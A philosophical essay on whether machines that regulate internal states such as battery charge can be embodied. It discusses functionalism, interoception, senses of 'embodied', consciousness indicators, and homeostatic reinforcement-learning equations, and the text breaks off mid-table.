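# Whether artificial systems with body-regulation functions can count as embodied

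## What is claimed, and what "embodied" can mean

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, embodiment is the dependence of a mind on its body. When an animal is hungry, for example, food holds its attention more firmly than after a meal, and the animal will put up with more trouble or danger to get it. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built robots whose behaviour looks similar. *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* (Baxter, 2007) describes how these electromechanical "tortoises" moved constantly, avoided obstacles, and went towards or away from light depending on their battery charge. In both the animal and the tortoise, an internal shortage changes what it seeks in its surroundings. Philosophers disagree over whether this is a reason to say that the tortoise has a body in the sense that the animal does, or whether it is simply a machine with a battery.

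Most of the terms in this dispute come from physiology. Interoception means sensing, interpreting and using signals about the internal condition of one's own body. Thirst is a familiar example, but some interoception is unfelt. Levels of leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue, are lower before a meal, and the brain responds to them as a sign of how much energy the body has. According to Scholarpedia, the physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the word "interoceptive" in the early twentieth century to distinguish internal sensing from the outward senses and the sense of one's muscles. Researchers have since widened the term, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a current consensus that it covers integrating and interpreting the signals as well as registering them. Some sources also include regulation. *The Emerging Science of Interoception* (Chen, Schloesser and colleagues,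 2021) has "regulating" in its subtitle, and *Interoception Research*, from NCCIH, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, counts as interoception both the sensing signals that travel from the organs to the central nervous system and the regulating signals that travel back.

The choice of definition matters for machines because "this machine has interoception" can be a very small claim or a fairly large one. A phone's battery gauge only registers charge. A delivery robot does much more when it reads its gauge, compares the reading with the distance home and turns back.

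Homeostasis is keeping an internal variable within the range the system needs, as a mammal does with its temperature by sweating and shivering. Allostasis is regulating in advance, by predicting what the body will need. A runner's heart speeds up before the race starts, and a robot might charge itself before a long errand even though its battery is still half full. Perception, learning or choice that changes with the system's internal condition can be called body-state-modulated processing. The hungry animal and the tortoise both show some of it.

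The remaining terms come from philosophy. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not its material. On this view, pain, for example, is whatever state injury causes and that in turn causes flinching, distress and later avoidance. The role is what the state does, and the realiser is the physical thing that does it. Multiple realisability is the possibility that different physical things fill the same role. For example, a steam engine can hold its speed steady with a pair of weighted arms that swing outwards as it runs faster and close the throttle, while a modern engine can fill the same role with a speed sensor and a chip.

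Hilary Putnam, one of functionalism's founders, took his inspiration from the way the same program can run on different computers, as Shiller (2023) recounts in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*. Putnam was reacting against type identity theory, which identifies each kind of experience with a kind of neural activity. Its stock example, which nobody meant to be taken seriously, was that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a class of nerve fibre. Shiller's main objection is that the theory is chauvinistic. Human brains differ enough from those of dogs, fish and octopuses that a theory tied to human circuits would probably deny those animals any experience in common with us. He is writing about consciousness, but this part of his argument applies more easily to embodiment. An octopus has three hearts and copper-based blood, and no one thinks it is less embodied than a dog.

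### The functionalist argument

Set out in steps, the functionalist case for an embodied machine runs like this:

1. To be embodied, in the relevant sense, is to have states that fill the body's regulatory role. Such states track the system's internal condition, help to keep it within the range in which the system can go on working, and shape what the system attends to, learns and chooses.
2. Different materials can fill that role.
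3. This system has states that fill it.
4. So this system is embodied, in the relevant sense.

Steps 1 and 3 are enough to entail the conclusion. The argument includes step 2 because step 3 would be indefensible without it. If only living tissue could fill the role, a critic could dismiss every machine without examining it. The argument also depends heavily on what "relevant sense" means, and much of the disagreement is about whether regulation should count as embodiment in that sense.

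Critics of step 1 say that filling a regulatory role is the wrong test for embodiment, or at best half of the right one. Pace Giannotta (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Science Fiction*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edmund Husserl between the body as an object, which anyone can observe moving and reacting, and the lived body, which a subject experiences from within and which has sensations of pleasure and pain. He calls a mind grounded only in the first kind of body weakly embodied, and a mind grounded in a living, felt body strongly embodied. On his view, a robot could meet every requirement of step 1 and still be only weakly embodied. Other critics think that only a living body counts. Some people who are quite sympathetic to the idea of machine embodiment also object to step 1, because they think embodiment is a matter of perceiving and moving and that internal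 regulation is therefore irrelevant.

A critic of step 2 holds that the role needs a certain material, a position known as substrate dependence. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), which assesses AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness, reports two versions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that metabolism exploits the constant random motion of molecules in water at the nanometre scale, so artificial systems can resemble organisms only coarsely. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggest that self-maintenance may depend on what a system is made of. Both proposals are about consciousness, but Godfrey-Smith's starts from a claim about what living bodies do, so it also bears on embodiment, provided that the body's role has to be described in that much detail.

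That proviso concerns grain, which is how much physical detail a description of a role includes. Grain determines which step this objection applies to. If the description is fine enough to include molecular traffic, circuits may well be unable to fill the role, and step 2 fails. If the description is as coarse as "keep energy up and let shortage change priorities", a machine can plainly fill the role, and a critic who still objects has to reject step 1 and say that embodiment does not consist in the coarse role.

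Shiller thinks there is rather limited evidence that circuits cannot implement the organisation behind consciousness, and he cites the striking abilities of modern neural networks as evidence that they can. That seems reasonable for perception and reasoning. The argument is much weaker for bodily functions, because skill with language or images is little evidence that a circuit can do what a liver does.

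At step 3, a critic can accept the functionalist's argument in principle and still deny that the particular machine is embodied. The critic might argue that the machine only simulates a body. A simulation here is a computation that represents a process and its changes, so a number in memory labelled "energy" might only represent an energy supply. The critic might also argue that the role exists only in an observer's interpretation.

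Sharkey and Ziemke (2001) pressed this second worry in *Mechanistic versus phenomenal embodiment* by drawing on the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. According to Baxter's summary of their paper, the horse was responding to small cues that the people around it gave unintentionally when the count was right. The sums had meaning only for the audience. Similarly, if an engineer programs a small robot to turn towards light and away from obstacles, a visitor may say that it likes light and doesn't want to hurt itself. But the robot is following rules that its maker chose, and the visitor is the one who attributes the liking to it. Sharkey and Ziemke take the same view of Walter's tortoises.

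The objection is strong against words such as "likes" and "wants", but weaker against the bare claim that charge governs the steering. A tortoise's charge level changes its path, and a flat battery stops it, whether or not anyone is watching. The horse story does show that a designer picked the goal, and a critic might fairly say that a need somebody else installed is not yet the machine's own.

Readers who accept the conclusion may still take it to mean more than the argument supports. *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009) is an early complaint about this problem. Its abstract says it is a tautology that a robot which perceives and acts in the world must be embodied, and that people often combine this tautology with false premises, such as that intelligence requires a particular type of body. Proving that a robot is embodied in an undemanding sense does not justify conclusions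 that depend on a more demanding sense.

### Six senses of "embodied"

The senses of "embodied" are easy to confuse because the less demanding ones apply to so many things. Riegler (2002) complained in *When is a cognitive system embodied?* that nobody seemed able to define the word without including trivial cases. Ziemke (2003) sorted existing uses into six in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*: structural coupling with an environment, a history of such coupling, having a physical body, having an organism-like body, being a living organism, and social embodiment. His list is the best guide to the older literature, but it does not quite match the distinctions needed for the argument about regulation. Six senses matter for that argument: being materially realised, being physically coupled to one's surroundings, having a sensorimotor body, modelling how one's outputs change one's inputs,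 regulating one's internal condition, and being alive.

Material realisation is the least demanding sense of "embodied". Every AI system runs on physical hardware, so, as Pace Giannotta observes, all of them are embodied in this very general sense. Butlin and colleagues point out that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has no body, even though physical memory devices store the weights that define it. How a program relates to its own hardware is a separate question from whether it has a body. In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) coins the word "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the parts of an algorithm, and keeps "embodiment" for a mind's relation to its means of dealing with the world. A chip built solely to mine Bitcoin has a high degree of enbrainment, because particular circuits repeatedly carry out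 particular stages of the calculation, but it has no means of dealing with the world beyond taking in data and giving it out.

Physical coupling is a slightly stricter notion of embodiment. Tom Quick and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a system is embodied in an environment if each can disturb the state of the other. Their example was a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, where the wind wears at the rock and the rock deflects the wind. Ziemke remarks that few cognitive scientists would call this embodied cognition, and he cites Riegler's objection that every system is coupled to its environment in some way. Some writers have loosened the idea further and count software agents with no ordinary body, as long as they interact with some environment of their own.

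Riegler proposed that a system is embodied if it has gained competence within the environment in which it developed. A chair fails this condition despite having a physical body, while a program that organised itself through interaction might meet it without one. The condition matters for regulation because it offers one way to decide whether a need belongs to the system or to its designer. A robot that had learned to keep itself charged would meet the condition more easily than one whose designer had built in the response.

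A sensorimotor body has sensors and motors directed at the world. Ziemke considers treating this as a separate notion but decides against it because nobody can say exactly how a sensor differs from any other channel through which the environment can disturb a system. That difficulty is real, but the category still excludes granite and AlexNet and includes Walter's tortoises, which is roughly what people want from it.

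A stricter notion is what Ziemke calls organismoid embodiment, which requires a body that resembles an organism's in form or in its senses. His simplest example is a small wheeled robot called Khepera, which Henrik Lund, Barbara Webb and John Hallam fitted with two microphones to model how crickets find one another by sound. They set the microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the internal processing the robot needed to respond to the right frequencies. The robot was unlike a cricket in nearly every other respect, so the spacing of its microphones was the only bodily detail that contributed to its cognition. Anyone who hopes to copy the inside of a body faces the same problem of finding out which details matter for cognition.

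Butlin and colleagues give the most precise current definition of embodiment. It is one of fourteen "indicator properties" that they say would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. A system has this property if it is "modeling output-input contingencies, including some systematic effects", and uses that model "in perception or control". For example, when a person turns her head, the whole visual scene slides sideways, but her brain allows for the effect of the turn, so she does not take the room to be moving. The other standard example is limb movement, where a running prediction of where the arm should be lets a person correct a reach halfway through.

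The clause about use matters as much as the clause about modelling. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best human Go players, had a model of what would follow from its moves, but used it to plan. It had no position in a space and no effectors to control. Butlin and colleagues therefore count it as an agent that is not embodied.

Their definition also gives some results that sound odd at first. PaLM-E, a language and vision model from 2023, can plan for a robot, and a second network, the policy unit, turns its plans into movements. The complete system has a robot body and works in rooms with people in them. But engineers trained the two networks separately, in effect to imitate human behaviour, so the complete system never learned from the consequences of its own outputs. The authors find it hard to see how it could have acquired the right kind of model. They see a better case for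 the policy unit alone, because it receives some recent observations along with its instructions and might in principle detect that a block it is supposed to push east is sliding north.

The "virtual rodent" that Josh Merel and colleagues built in 2019 exists only in simulation. Its body has 38 degrees of freedom and follows the anatomy of a laboratory rat. A recurrent network learned by trial and reward to move it through four tasks, using visual input and a sense of its own posture. Butlin and colleagues accept that a system controlling a virtual avatar can be embodied, and they call this one a promising candidate, but they stop short of saying that it qualifies. Nothing in its surroundings moved unless the rodent moved it, and a stock of set movements such as running and rearing might have been enough for the tasks, in which case the network did not need a self-model. The simulated rodent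 still looks like a stronger candidate for embodiment than the physical machine. Readers who find that absurd probably have a different sense of "embodied" in mind.

The result follows from computational functionalism, which Butlin and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis. This is the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Two systems can perform the same computations in different surroundings, so on this hypothesis no indicator can depend on what lies outside the system. Their example is a system that works to stop an "energy measure" from falling too low, even though an operator supplies its power regardless and it would keep running if the measure dropped to zero. Its computations could match, step for step, those of a system that would die if its energy ran out. An indicator that separated the two would contradict the hypothesis,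 so Butlin and colleagues word their conditions to cover only what happens within the system.

This affects the functionalist argument, because on Butlin and colleagues' list of indicators, a robot that balanced its charge against its temperature would score for agency but gain nothing for embodiment. They considered an indicator for self-maintenance but left it out, because a version that ignored the outside world would go against the spirit of the theories behind it. Their embodiment indicator doesn't mention charge, heat, damage or any other internal condition. Homeostasis appears under agency, where the indicator gives extra weight to "flexible responsiveness to competing goals", and the motivating example is an animal that has to balance several bodily needs at once.

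Internal regulation therefore needs its own sense of "embodied". A system is internally regulated if it keeps some internal variable within the range it needs, and for the functionalist argument that variable must also shape what the system attends to, learns or chooses. Ziemke's list has no separate entry for this either. The nearest is organismic embodiment, which counts only living organisms as embodied. An organism holds its own organisation constant, whereas an ordinary homeostatic machine holds a temperature or a pressure constant. Shiller's phrase about a mind's means of dealing with the world also focuses on what is outside the system. The reason may be partly historical, since researchers in embodied AI were reacting against programs that reasoned without moving, and robots were the natural response. The neglected thesis, that the internal, physiological body matters fundamentally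 to cognition and consciousness, can be called internal embodiment. The philosopher Mog Stapleton, who defends it, calls it "proper embodiment".

Regulation without movement is common. A server in a data centre, for example, slows its processor when the chip gets too hot. This keeps its temperature within the range it needs, though the server has no limbs, no location that matters to its work and no model of how its outputs affect its inputs. It is still a weak example, because heat changes how fast the server works but not what it works on. Walter's tortoise is a stronger one, because its battery charge changes where it goes.

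The table compares some of these systems on five of the senses of "embodied". It leaves out material realisation, which all of them have. The entries for AlphaGo, PaLM-E and the rodent follow the descriptions by Butlin and colleagues.

| System | Coupled to surroundings | Outward sensors and motors | Models effects of its outputs, for perception or control | Regulates an internal variable | Alive |
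|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite outcrop | yes | no | no | no | no |
| AlphaGo | barely | no | no, only for planning | no | no |
| Server that slows when hot | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Walter's tortoise | yes | yes | no | charge alters its steering | no |
| PaLM-E with its robot | yes | yes | doubtful | no | no |
| Virtual rodent | in simulation | in simulation | plausible, not shown | no | no |
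| Rat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the rat has a "yes" in every column. Among the machines, a "yes" in one column does not reliably predict a "yes" in another. The tortoise is a far cruder device than the PaLM-E robot, but it is the only one of the two whose internal condition affects what it does.

### Embodied and conscious

Sharkey and Ziemke distinguished two kinds of embodiment, at opposite ends of a continuum, and the distinction bears on how all these senses relate to experience. In mechanistic embodiment, cognition is embodied in the control architecture of a machine that senses and acts, while phenomenal embodiment is the embodiment of a subjective world. In Baxter's summary, the mechanistic idea descends from early work on reflexes and on how simple animals move towards or away from a stimulus, and Walter's tortoises are its model examples. The phenomenal idea descends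 from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each organism lives in a world made up of what it can perceive and do. On this view, cognition is a process of a living body. Sharkey and Ziemke concluded that robots built with the technology of the time could not be strongly embodied in either sense, but could be weakly embodied, meaning that a scientist could usefully study them as if they were organisms.

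Phenomenal embodiment, by definition, requires a subject of experience. If "embodied" is used in this sense, asking whether a machine is embodied is partly asking whether it is conscious, and the functionalist argument needs a theory of consciousness from its first step. The same is true of the felt body that Pace Giannotta requires for strong embodiment. In the other senses, including internal regulation, whether a machine is embodied and whether it is conscious are separate questions, and inferring one answer from the other requires an extra premise.

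Being embodied does not establish that a system is conscious. Pace Giannotta mentions a missile that follows an aeroplane, adjusting its course as the target moves. Its sensors and motors couple it tightly to its surroundings, but nothing in that description requires it to feel anything. Regulating an internal body does not establish consciousness either. Butlin and colleagues note that the human brain controls the release of hormones without any awareness. If a regulatory process can happen without awareness in humans, its presence in a robot cannot settle whether the robot feels anything.

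A defender might answer that one hormone loop is too simple, and that feeling arises when several needs compete. An animal that is both thirsty and frightened has to compare two very different kinds of urgency, and some theorists suggest that pleasantness and unpleasantness serve as the common currency for the comparison. If they are right, a machine that weighed several internal needs against one another would be a better candidate for consciousness than one with a single loop. But this conclusion depends on the common-currency proposal, which one could reject while accepting everything in the functionalist argument about bodies. A machine might also compare its needs in some other currency. Butlin and colleagues claim only that systems with more of their indicators are better candidates, not that any particular indicator is required.

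Philosophers also disagree about whether a conscious system must be embodied. Some, including Galen Strawson, hold that a being entirely incapable of action could at least conceivably have experience. Susan Hurley argued that consciousness requires a perspective, and that having a perspective involves keeping track of how what one perceives depends on what one does. If she is right, a conscious system must be embodied in something like the sense of the Butlin indicator, but it does not follow that the system regulates anything inside itself. Conversely, a person with total paralysis has lost nearly all movement, but her temperature, blood sugar and breathing still need constant regulation, by her own body or with a machine's help.

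A functionalist about embodiment also need not be a functionalist about consciousness. Someone who thinks that pain is a kind of neural activity can accept all four steps of the argument, agree that a certain robot is embodied, and deny that it feels pain. Conversely, computational functionalism allows a system to be conscious without being embodied. The system with the idle energy measure could be conscious if its computations were of the right kind, even though its survival does not depend on that measure. Butlin and colleagues accept a similar result for their own indicator. A system could satisfy it by learning a model of how its outputs affect its inputs, even if the model was based on pure coincidences and so misrepresented the system as an embodied agent.

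Some arguments against machine consciousness therefore don't count against machine embodiment. Godfrey-Smith's argument about molecules in water applies to both, because it rests on a claim about how bodies work. But the argument that pain is a particular kind of nerve activity, even if it is sound, leaves open whether a robot that keeps its battery charged has a body.

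## Specifying the regulatory role of a body

According to the functionalist argument, a robot that keeps its battery charged has a body if its charge plays the same role for it that an animal's internal condition plays for the animal. Checking this requires knowing what that role is. Philosophers have a well-developed account of how a body can matter to a mind through its function, but they based it on examples involving hands, eyes and notebooks. Researchers who model appetite in animals or design learning machines have described the role of internal condition more exactly.

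### A body as whatever does a body's job

Andy Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, separates two ideas that writers on embodiment often treat as one. The first is that the details of the human body help shape human minds, so a creature with a very different body could not have a mind like ours. The second, which he calls extended functionalism, is that the body matters as a means of forming a larger system. By moving, looking and writing things down, a person joins her brain, body and surroundings into this system, and some of her mental states depend on how the whole is organised. In *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, Stapleton quotes his summary that parts of the body and the world can sometimes be "proper parts of larger mechanisms" that determine, or help to determine, our mental states.

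Clark illustrates this with three accountants. Ada works quickly through long columns of figures by copying intermediate results onto a pad and looking back at them. Adder, a snake-like creature on a touch screen, wriggles to produce symbols that it can read by feel. Odder does some of the steps in its head that Ada and Adder do by acting and perceiving. If all three follow the same procedure, an extended functionalist can say that they share the same accounting thoughts, even though their bodies differ and the steps happen in different places. Clark makes a partial exception for experiences of space. He finds it plausible that being ready to turn towards a sound is part of hearing it as coming from the left, but he still sees no reason to think that a mind like ours needs a body shaped like ours.

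At the end of the paper he defines the body itself by its role. He suggests that, for cognitive science, the body is whatever serves as the place where willed action starts and where sensing and acting meet, the means by which a thinker makes use of its surroundings, and the stable platform that the thinker's calculations can take for granted. Such a body could be virtual or scattered over several places.

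Clark's definition is useful to anyone who thinks a machine can be embodied, because it defines a body by what it does. But his list of functions leaves out temperature, blood sugar and damage. He says it is a contingent fact that the human body is both the centre of metabolism and the bridge to the world, and that the two roles could be separated. If a woman operated a distant robot through a good enough link, her body in Clark's sense might be where the robot is, while her metabolism continued in the control room. A defender of internal regulation can also define a body by what it does, but has to specify a different function.

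Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, explains why functionalism permits this sort of move. Functionalists traditionally described causal roles in terms of sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, which suggests a system that ends at the skin. Wheeler instead describes them in terms of the system's inputs, outputs and other states, wherever its edges are. He combines this with Clark and David Chalmers's parity principle, under which we should count a process outside the head as thinking if we would count it as thinking inside the head, so pen and paper can be part of a multiplication.

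Wheeler also needs to show that one function can have different realisers. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa had argued that a process as distinctive as thinking probably depends on equally distinctive processes, which in practice means neurons. Wheeler answers with an example from biochemistry. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but the enzymes have unrelated sequences, fold into different shapes and use different chemical reactions. Wheeler is defending a claim about minds, but the example suits bodies even better, because clearing alcohol is something a body does. It is still fairly weak support for machine embodiment, because both realisers are proteins made by living cells. The example shows that the chemistry of a bodily function can vary, but leaves open whether a circuit could perform one.

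A definition by role also has to leave some things out. Rob Rupert objects that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as the generation effect, in which people remember pairs of items better when they make up the connection themselves. Wheeler replies that if a person's memory worked without this effect, psychologists would not conclude that she had no memory. The same reasoning applies to bodies. A mammal that never got goose bumps would still regulate its temperature, so a list of everything that human bodies do would be a poor definition of the role. Wheeler accepts that some fine details matter, so his reply doesn't settle which bodily details belong in the role.

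Wheeler (2014), in *Revolution, Reform, or Business as Usual?*, points out that it is odd to rely on this tradition to defend embodiment. If the same thought can occur in many materials, a thinker's particular body is only the means of implementing it. He concludes that extended functionalism is the most plausible of the embodied views he examines and also "the least embodied of them all". A functionalist about internal regulation can partly answer this. The material may be optional, but the role itself refers to the system's own condition, so the system must have a condition to regulate, which Ada's accounting procedure does not require.

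### Why the inside of the body was left out

Stapleton offers an explanation of why this tradition said so little about physiology despite its interest in bodies. Cognitive science began by locating thought in the brain. Functionalism then implied that other things could do some of the brain's work, and researchers looked outward for them, to posture, gesture, tools and notebooks. They still regarded the organs as life support for the brain. If a racing heart affected someone's thinking, they assumed this was because the brain represented it, so a functional description of the brain would already include everything about the heart that mattered.

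Stapleton thinks this assumption leaves the relevant system too small, although it has some support, since leptin affects how an animal looks for food largely because its brain responds to leptin. She argues that interoception, which gives an animal a rough sense of how its body is faring, is plausibly the basis of a minimal sense of value, and so of having motives of one's own. She also draws on Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar's 2009 model of perception, in which the brain first makes a quick guess about the gist of a scene and then fills in the details from past experience. The stored experience includes internal sensations as well as sights and movements, so information about the body enters while the percept is still forming. On the older view, any feeling about an object arrived only after the brain had finished perceiving it.

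Barrett and Bar's model suggests that a functional description of perception is incomplete if it leaves out the body's condition. The model does not refute the assumption that whatever matters in the body is represented in the brain, because information about the body's condition could still affect perception by being represented there. Stapleton concludes that an artificial system with values of its own may need a "functionally equivalent" internal body. A functionalist can accept this, but would find Stapleton's full thesis harder to accept, because it adds that the particular details of how a body is built also matter to cognition.

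### A functional definition of interoception

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) is a review that turns ideas from physiology into designs for artificial agents. It gives one of the more specific accounts of what an artificial equivalent of bodily regulation would have to do, defining artificial interoception by what a signal does in the system, whatever the signal's physical origin. Candidate signals include energy supply, heat, and motor strain, as well as less obviously bodily quantities such as the system's uncertainty or the statistics of its prediction errors.

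A signal of this kind qualifies only if the architecture encodes the system's internal condition relative to the limits within which it can keep working. The encoded condition must influence how the system evaluates and selects actions. It must also contribute to regulation on several timescales by helping the system correct current departures, anticipate later ones, and guide its exploration of its surroundings.

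Candia-Rivera contrasts interoceptive signals with passive telemetry, which is internal readings that don't affect control. A warehouse robot that only sends its charge and motor temperature to a screen is producing telemetry. If it also chooses lighter loads as the motor warms up, the same sensors supply interoceptive signals.

To make the definition testable, Candia-Rivera adds four measurable requirements:

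1. The agent keeps explicit internal variables that track its own operating state, and a tester can measure how accurate and how consistent over time they are.
2. These variables stay within bounded ranges when something outside disturbs them. Doing the task well is not enough.
3. The agent tracks its uncertainty in a calibrated way, and changes in uncertainty alter how fast it learns, how much it explores or how readily it decides.
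4. The agent changes its subgoals and behaviour when its internal state departs from where it should be, instead of relying only on rewards that somebody outside has defined.

Most of this fits the role in the functionalist argument, which was to track the internal condition, help keep it in range, and shape attention, learning and choice. The requirement about uncertainty fits less well, because an animal could regulate its salt without any calibrated estimate of its own uncertainty. A functionalist might therefore treat that requirement as a sign of sophisticated regulation rather than part of having a body. The four requirements also leave a gap, since none explicitly mentions perception.

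Candia-Rivera describes the criteria as empirical and says that artificial systems have no "existential concern or lived significance". The framework therefore does not include the claim that a system which meets the criteria has a body. The functionalist has to defend that claim separately.

### The equations

The framework comes with some fairly simple mathematics. Let v be the list of internal variables, such as charge and motor temperature. Its value at the next moment depends on its present value, the agent's action a and the external situation s:

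vₜ₊₁ = f(vₜ, aₜ, sₜ) + εₜ

Here t marks the moment, f is the rule by which the internal condition changes, and ε stands for internal variation or errors of estimation. The cost of being outside the preferred ranges is

c(v) = Σᵢ ρᵢ Φ(vᵢ; minᵢ, maxᵢ)

In this equation, vᵢ is one internal variable, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its preferred range, Φ is the penalty for leaving that range, and ρᵢ is a weight for the variable's importance. Σᵢ means that the weighted penalties for all the variables are added together. Suppose the warehouse robot should keep its charge between 30 and 100 per cent and its motor between 10 and 60 degrees. Suppose also that Φ is the number of units outside the range, and that charge has a weight of 2 and temperature a weight of 1. At 20 per cent and 65 degrees, the total penalty is 2 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 25. When both variables are within their ranges, the total is zero.

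The agent's reward for the moment is then

rₜ = task reward − λ c(vₜ)

where λ sets how much the internal condition counts against the task. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for serious internal instability. Subtraction alone can't guarantee that. With λ at 1, a delivery worth 40 points leaves the overheated, undercharged robot 15 points ahead, and in general a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite cost. The full framework has a separate arbitration layer that treats the limits as hard constraints, and this layer would have to do the protecting.

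The internal condition also acts on choice more directly, through the policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action:

π(a | s, v) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / τ(v) )

The left side is the probability of action a, given the situation and the internal condition. Q is the value the agent expects from the action, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "is proportional to". τ, called the temperature by analogy with physics, sets how random the choice is. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one about 98 per cent of the time at τ = 0.25, 73 per cent at τ = 1 and 56 per cent at τ = 4. In what Candia-Rivera calls conservative regulation, a worsening condition lowers τ, so the agent keeps to actions it already rates highly. In active search, a worsening condition raises τ, just as scarcity can push an animal into riskier exploration.

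In this equation, the temperature changes how reliably the agent picks its highest-valued action, but not which action that is. A robot that values delivering above charging will go on doing so at any temperature, however flat its battery. For a shortage to reverse the order, the expected value Q must also depend on the internal condition, but in Candia-Rivera's equation it depends only on the situation and the action. A system built strictly to the published formula would therefore have a kind of restlessness or caution, but nothing much like hunger. A designer can easily fix this by making the agent's value estimates depend on v as well.

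A separate "allostatic" signal represents anticipated trouble. The agent predicts its internal and external states over some number of future steps and scores each state for signs of trouble, such as closeness to a limit. It weights the signs by importance, counts later steps less, and adds up the results. If the total rises, the agent might become more cautious or look for more information, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Candia-Rivera compares this to a gut feeling. Whether anything in a machine works like somatic markers, the bodily signals in Damasio's account of choice, is a more specific question.

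### Reward as the fall in a need

An older line of work in neuroscience makes the value of things depend on the animal's internal condition from the start. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward, the designer stipulates the reward, whereas Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the animal's state. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* summarises their theory, this state is a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, and the animal's drive is the distance between that point and the desired one. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

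In a simple example, energy is the only regulated variable, its desired level is 100, and drive is the square of the distance from that level. The table shows the resulting reward for a meal that provides 20 units of energy.

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
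| 100 | 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The same meal is worth three times as much at 60 as at 80. It is worth nothing at 90 and has a negative value for an animal that is already full. The difference between 60 and 80 comes from squaring the distance. If the drive were the plain distance, the meal would be worth 20 at both levels, so a very hungry animal would gain no more from it than a slightly hungry one.

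Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking reward, so defined, is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. Some algebra shows why one would expect this. A learning agent usually maximises its total future reward, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If D is the drive and each reward is a fall in D, the total is

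(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase the total only by making later drives smaller, and the sooner ones count for more. An agent that maximizes only reward therefore behaves exactly like one that keeps its variables as near as possible to the desired point. Apart from the task reward, Candia-Rivera's formula has the same effect because it penalizes the agent for every moment spent out of range, so the two approaches differ less than they appear to.

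The theory is meant to describe animals, and there is some reason to take it seriously. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to salt and argues that a nutrient should reinforce behaviour more strongly when the animal has an appetite for it, because an animal that learned most from what it most needed would survive better. Most theories of reinforcement learning leave out both the physiological origin of reward and its dependence on the animal's state.

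### Networks and agents that regulate themselves

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built an image classifier whose regulated state was part of its own learning machinery. It classified either handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or articles of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Unlike in an ordinary classifier, the digits could also have excitatory or inhibitory effects on the network. According to a later abstract of the paper, they did this by altering its learning rate, which is how far the network adjusts itself after each example. Recognising a digit correctly helped the network to select whether to turn its internal state up or down.

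According to Man and colleagues, networks of this kind adapt to concept shift, in which the relation between the data and their correct labels changes over time. The learning rate matters here because a network that learns too slowly keeps applying the old labels, and one that learns too fast can lose what it has learned. These networks are relevant to the argument about bodies because what they recognise affects their condition, which in turn affects how they recognise things later. The weakness is that this loop exists by stipulation, since nothing about a handwritten 7 makes it nourishing or harmful. The regulated quantity is also a setting in a learning procedure, and critics will want to know whether regulating it counts as regulating a body or only as simulating one.

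The later paper *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (November 2024) applies the approach to an everyday behavior, eating over long periods. It combines rewards based on homeostasis with deep reinforcement learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns what to do. Candia-Rivera's 2026 framework covers more of a body's regulatory role than either of these systems, since it includes anticipation and exploration as well as correction, but it is a design that no one has tested as an agent.

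### Testing whether the role is filled

The better way to test whether an internal variable plays the regulatory role of a body is to change it while keeping everything else the same, and see whether perception, learning and choice change with it. Its label in a design document is weaker evidence, because a variable can be called "energy" or "fatigue" whatever it does.

Physiologists already do something like this with animals. Candia-Rivera cites research in which altering rodents' heart rate directly affected their emotion-related behaviour. Another experiment manipulated only information about heart rate. It gave people at risk of losing their balance false auditory feedback about their own heart rate, which could change how afraid they felt.

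Both interventions are easy to carry out on a robot. A tester can run copies of the trained software in the same room on the same job, once with a full battery and once with a low one. She can also keep the battery full and make the gauge read low. The false reading is useful because a low battery has effects unrelated to regulation, such as slowing the motors. If the robot turns towards the charger when only the reading has changed, the signal is guiding its behaviour. The tester should also check that the change in behaviour tends to bring the real variable back into range when it has left it, since a variable could influence behaviour without helping to regulate anything.

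For learning, she could let the robot find a charger at different levels of charge and measure how strongly it tends to return to that place. Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts a larger effect when the need was greater. For perception, she could show it identical camera images at two levels of charge and see whether it detects a faint charging sign more readily at the lower one. The equations above would not produce this effect on perception by themselves, so a machine built from them might pass the tests of learning and choice but fail the perception test. That failure matters if Stapleton is right about how early the body's condition affects what an animal perceives.

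The table lists the expected results for choice and learning in four robot designs when the tester changes only the robot's charge.

| Design | Immediate effect on choice | Effect on what it learns from recharging |
|---|---|---|
| Charge appears on an office screen | none | none |
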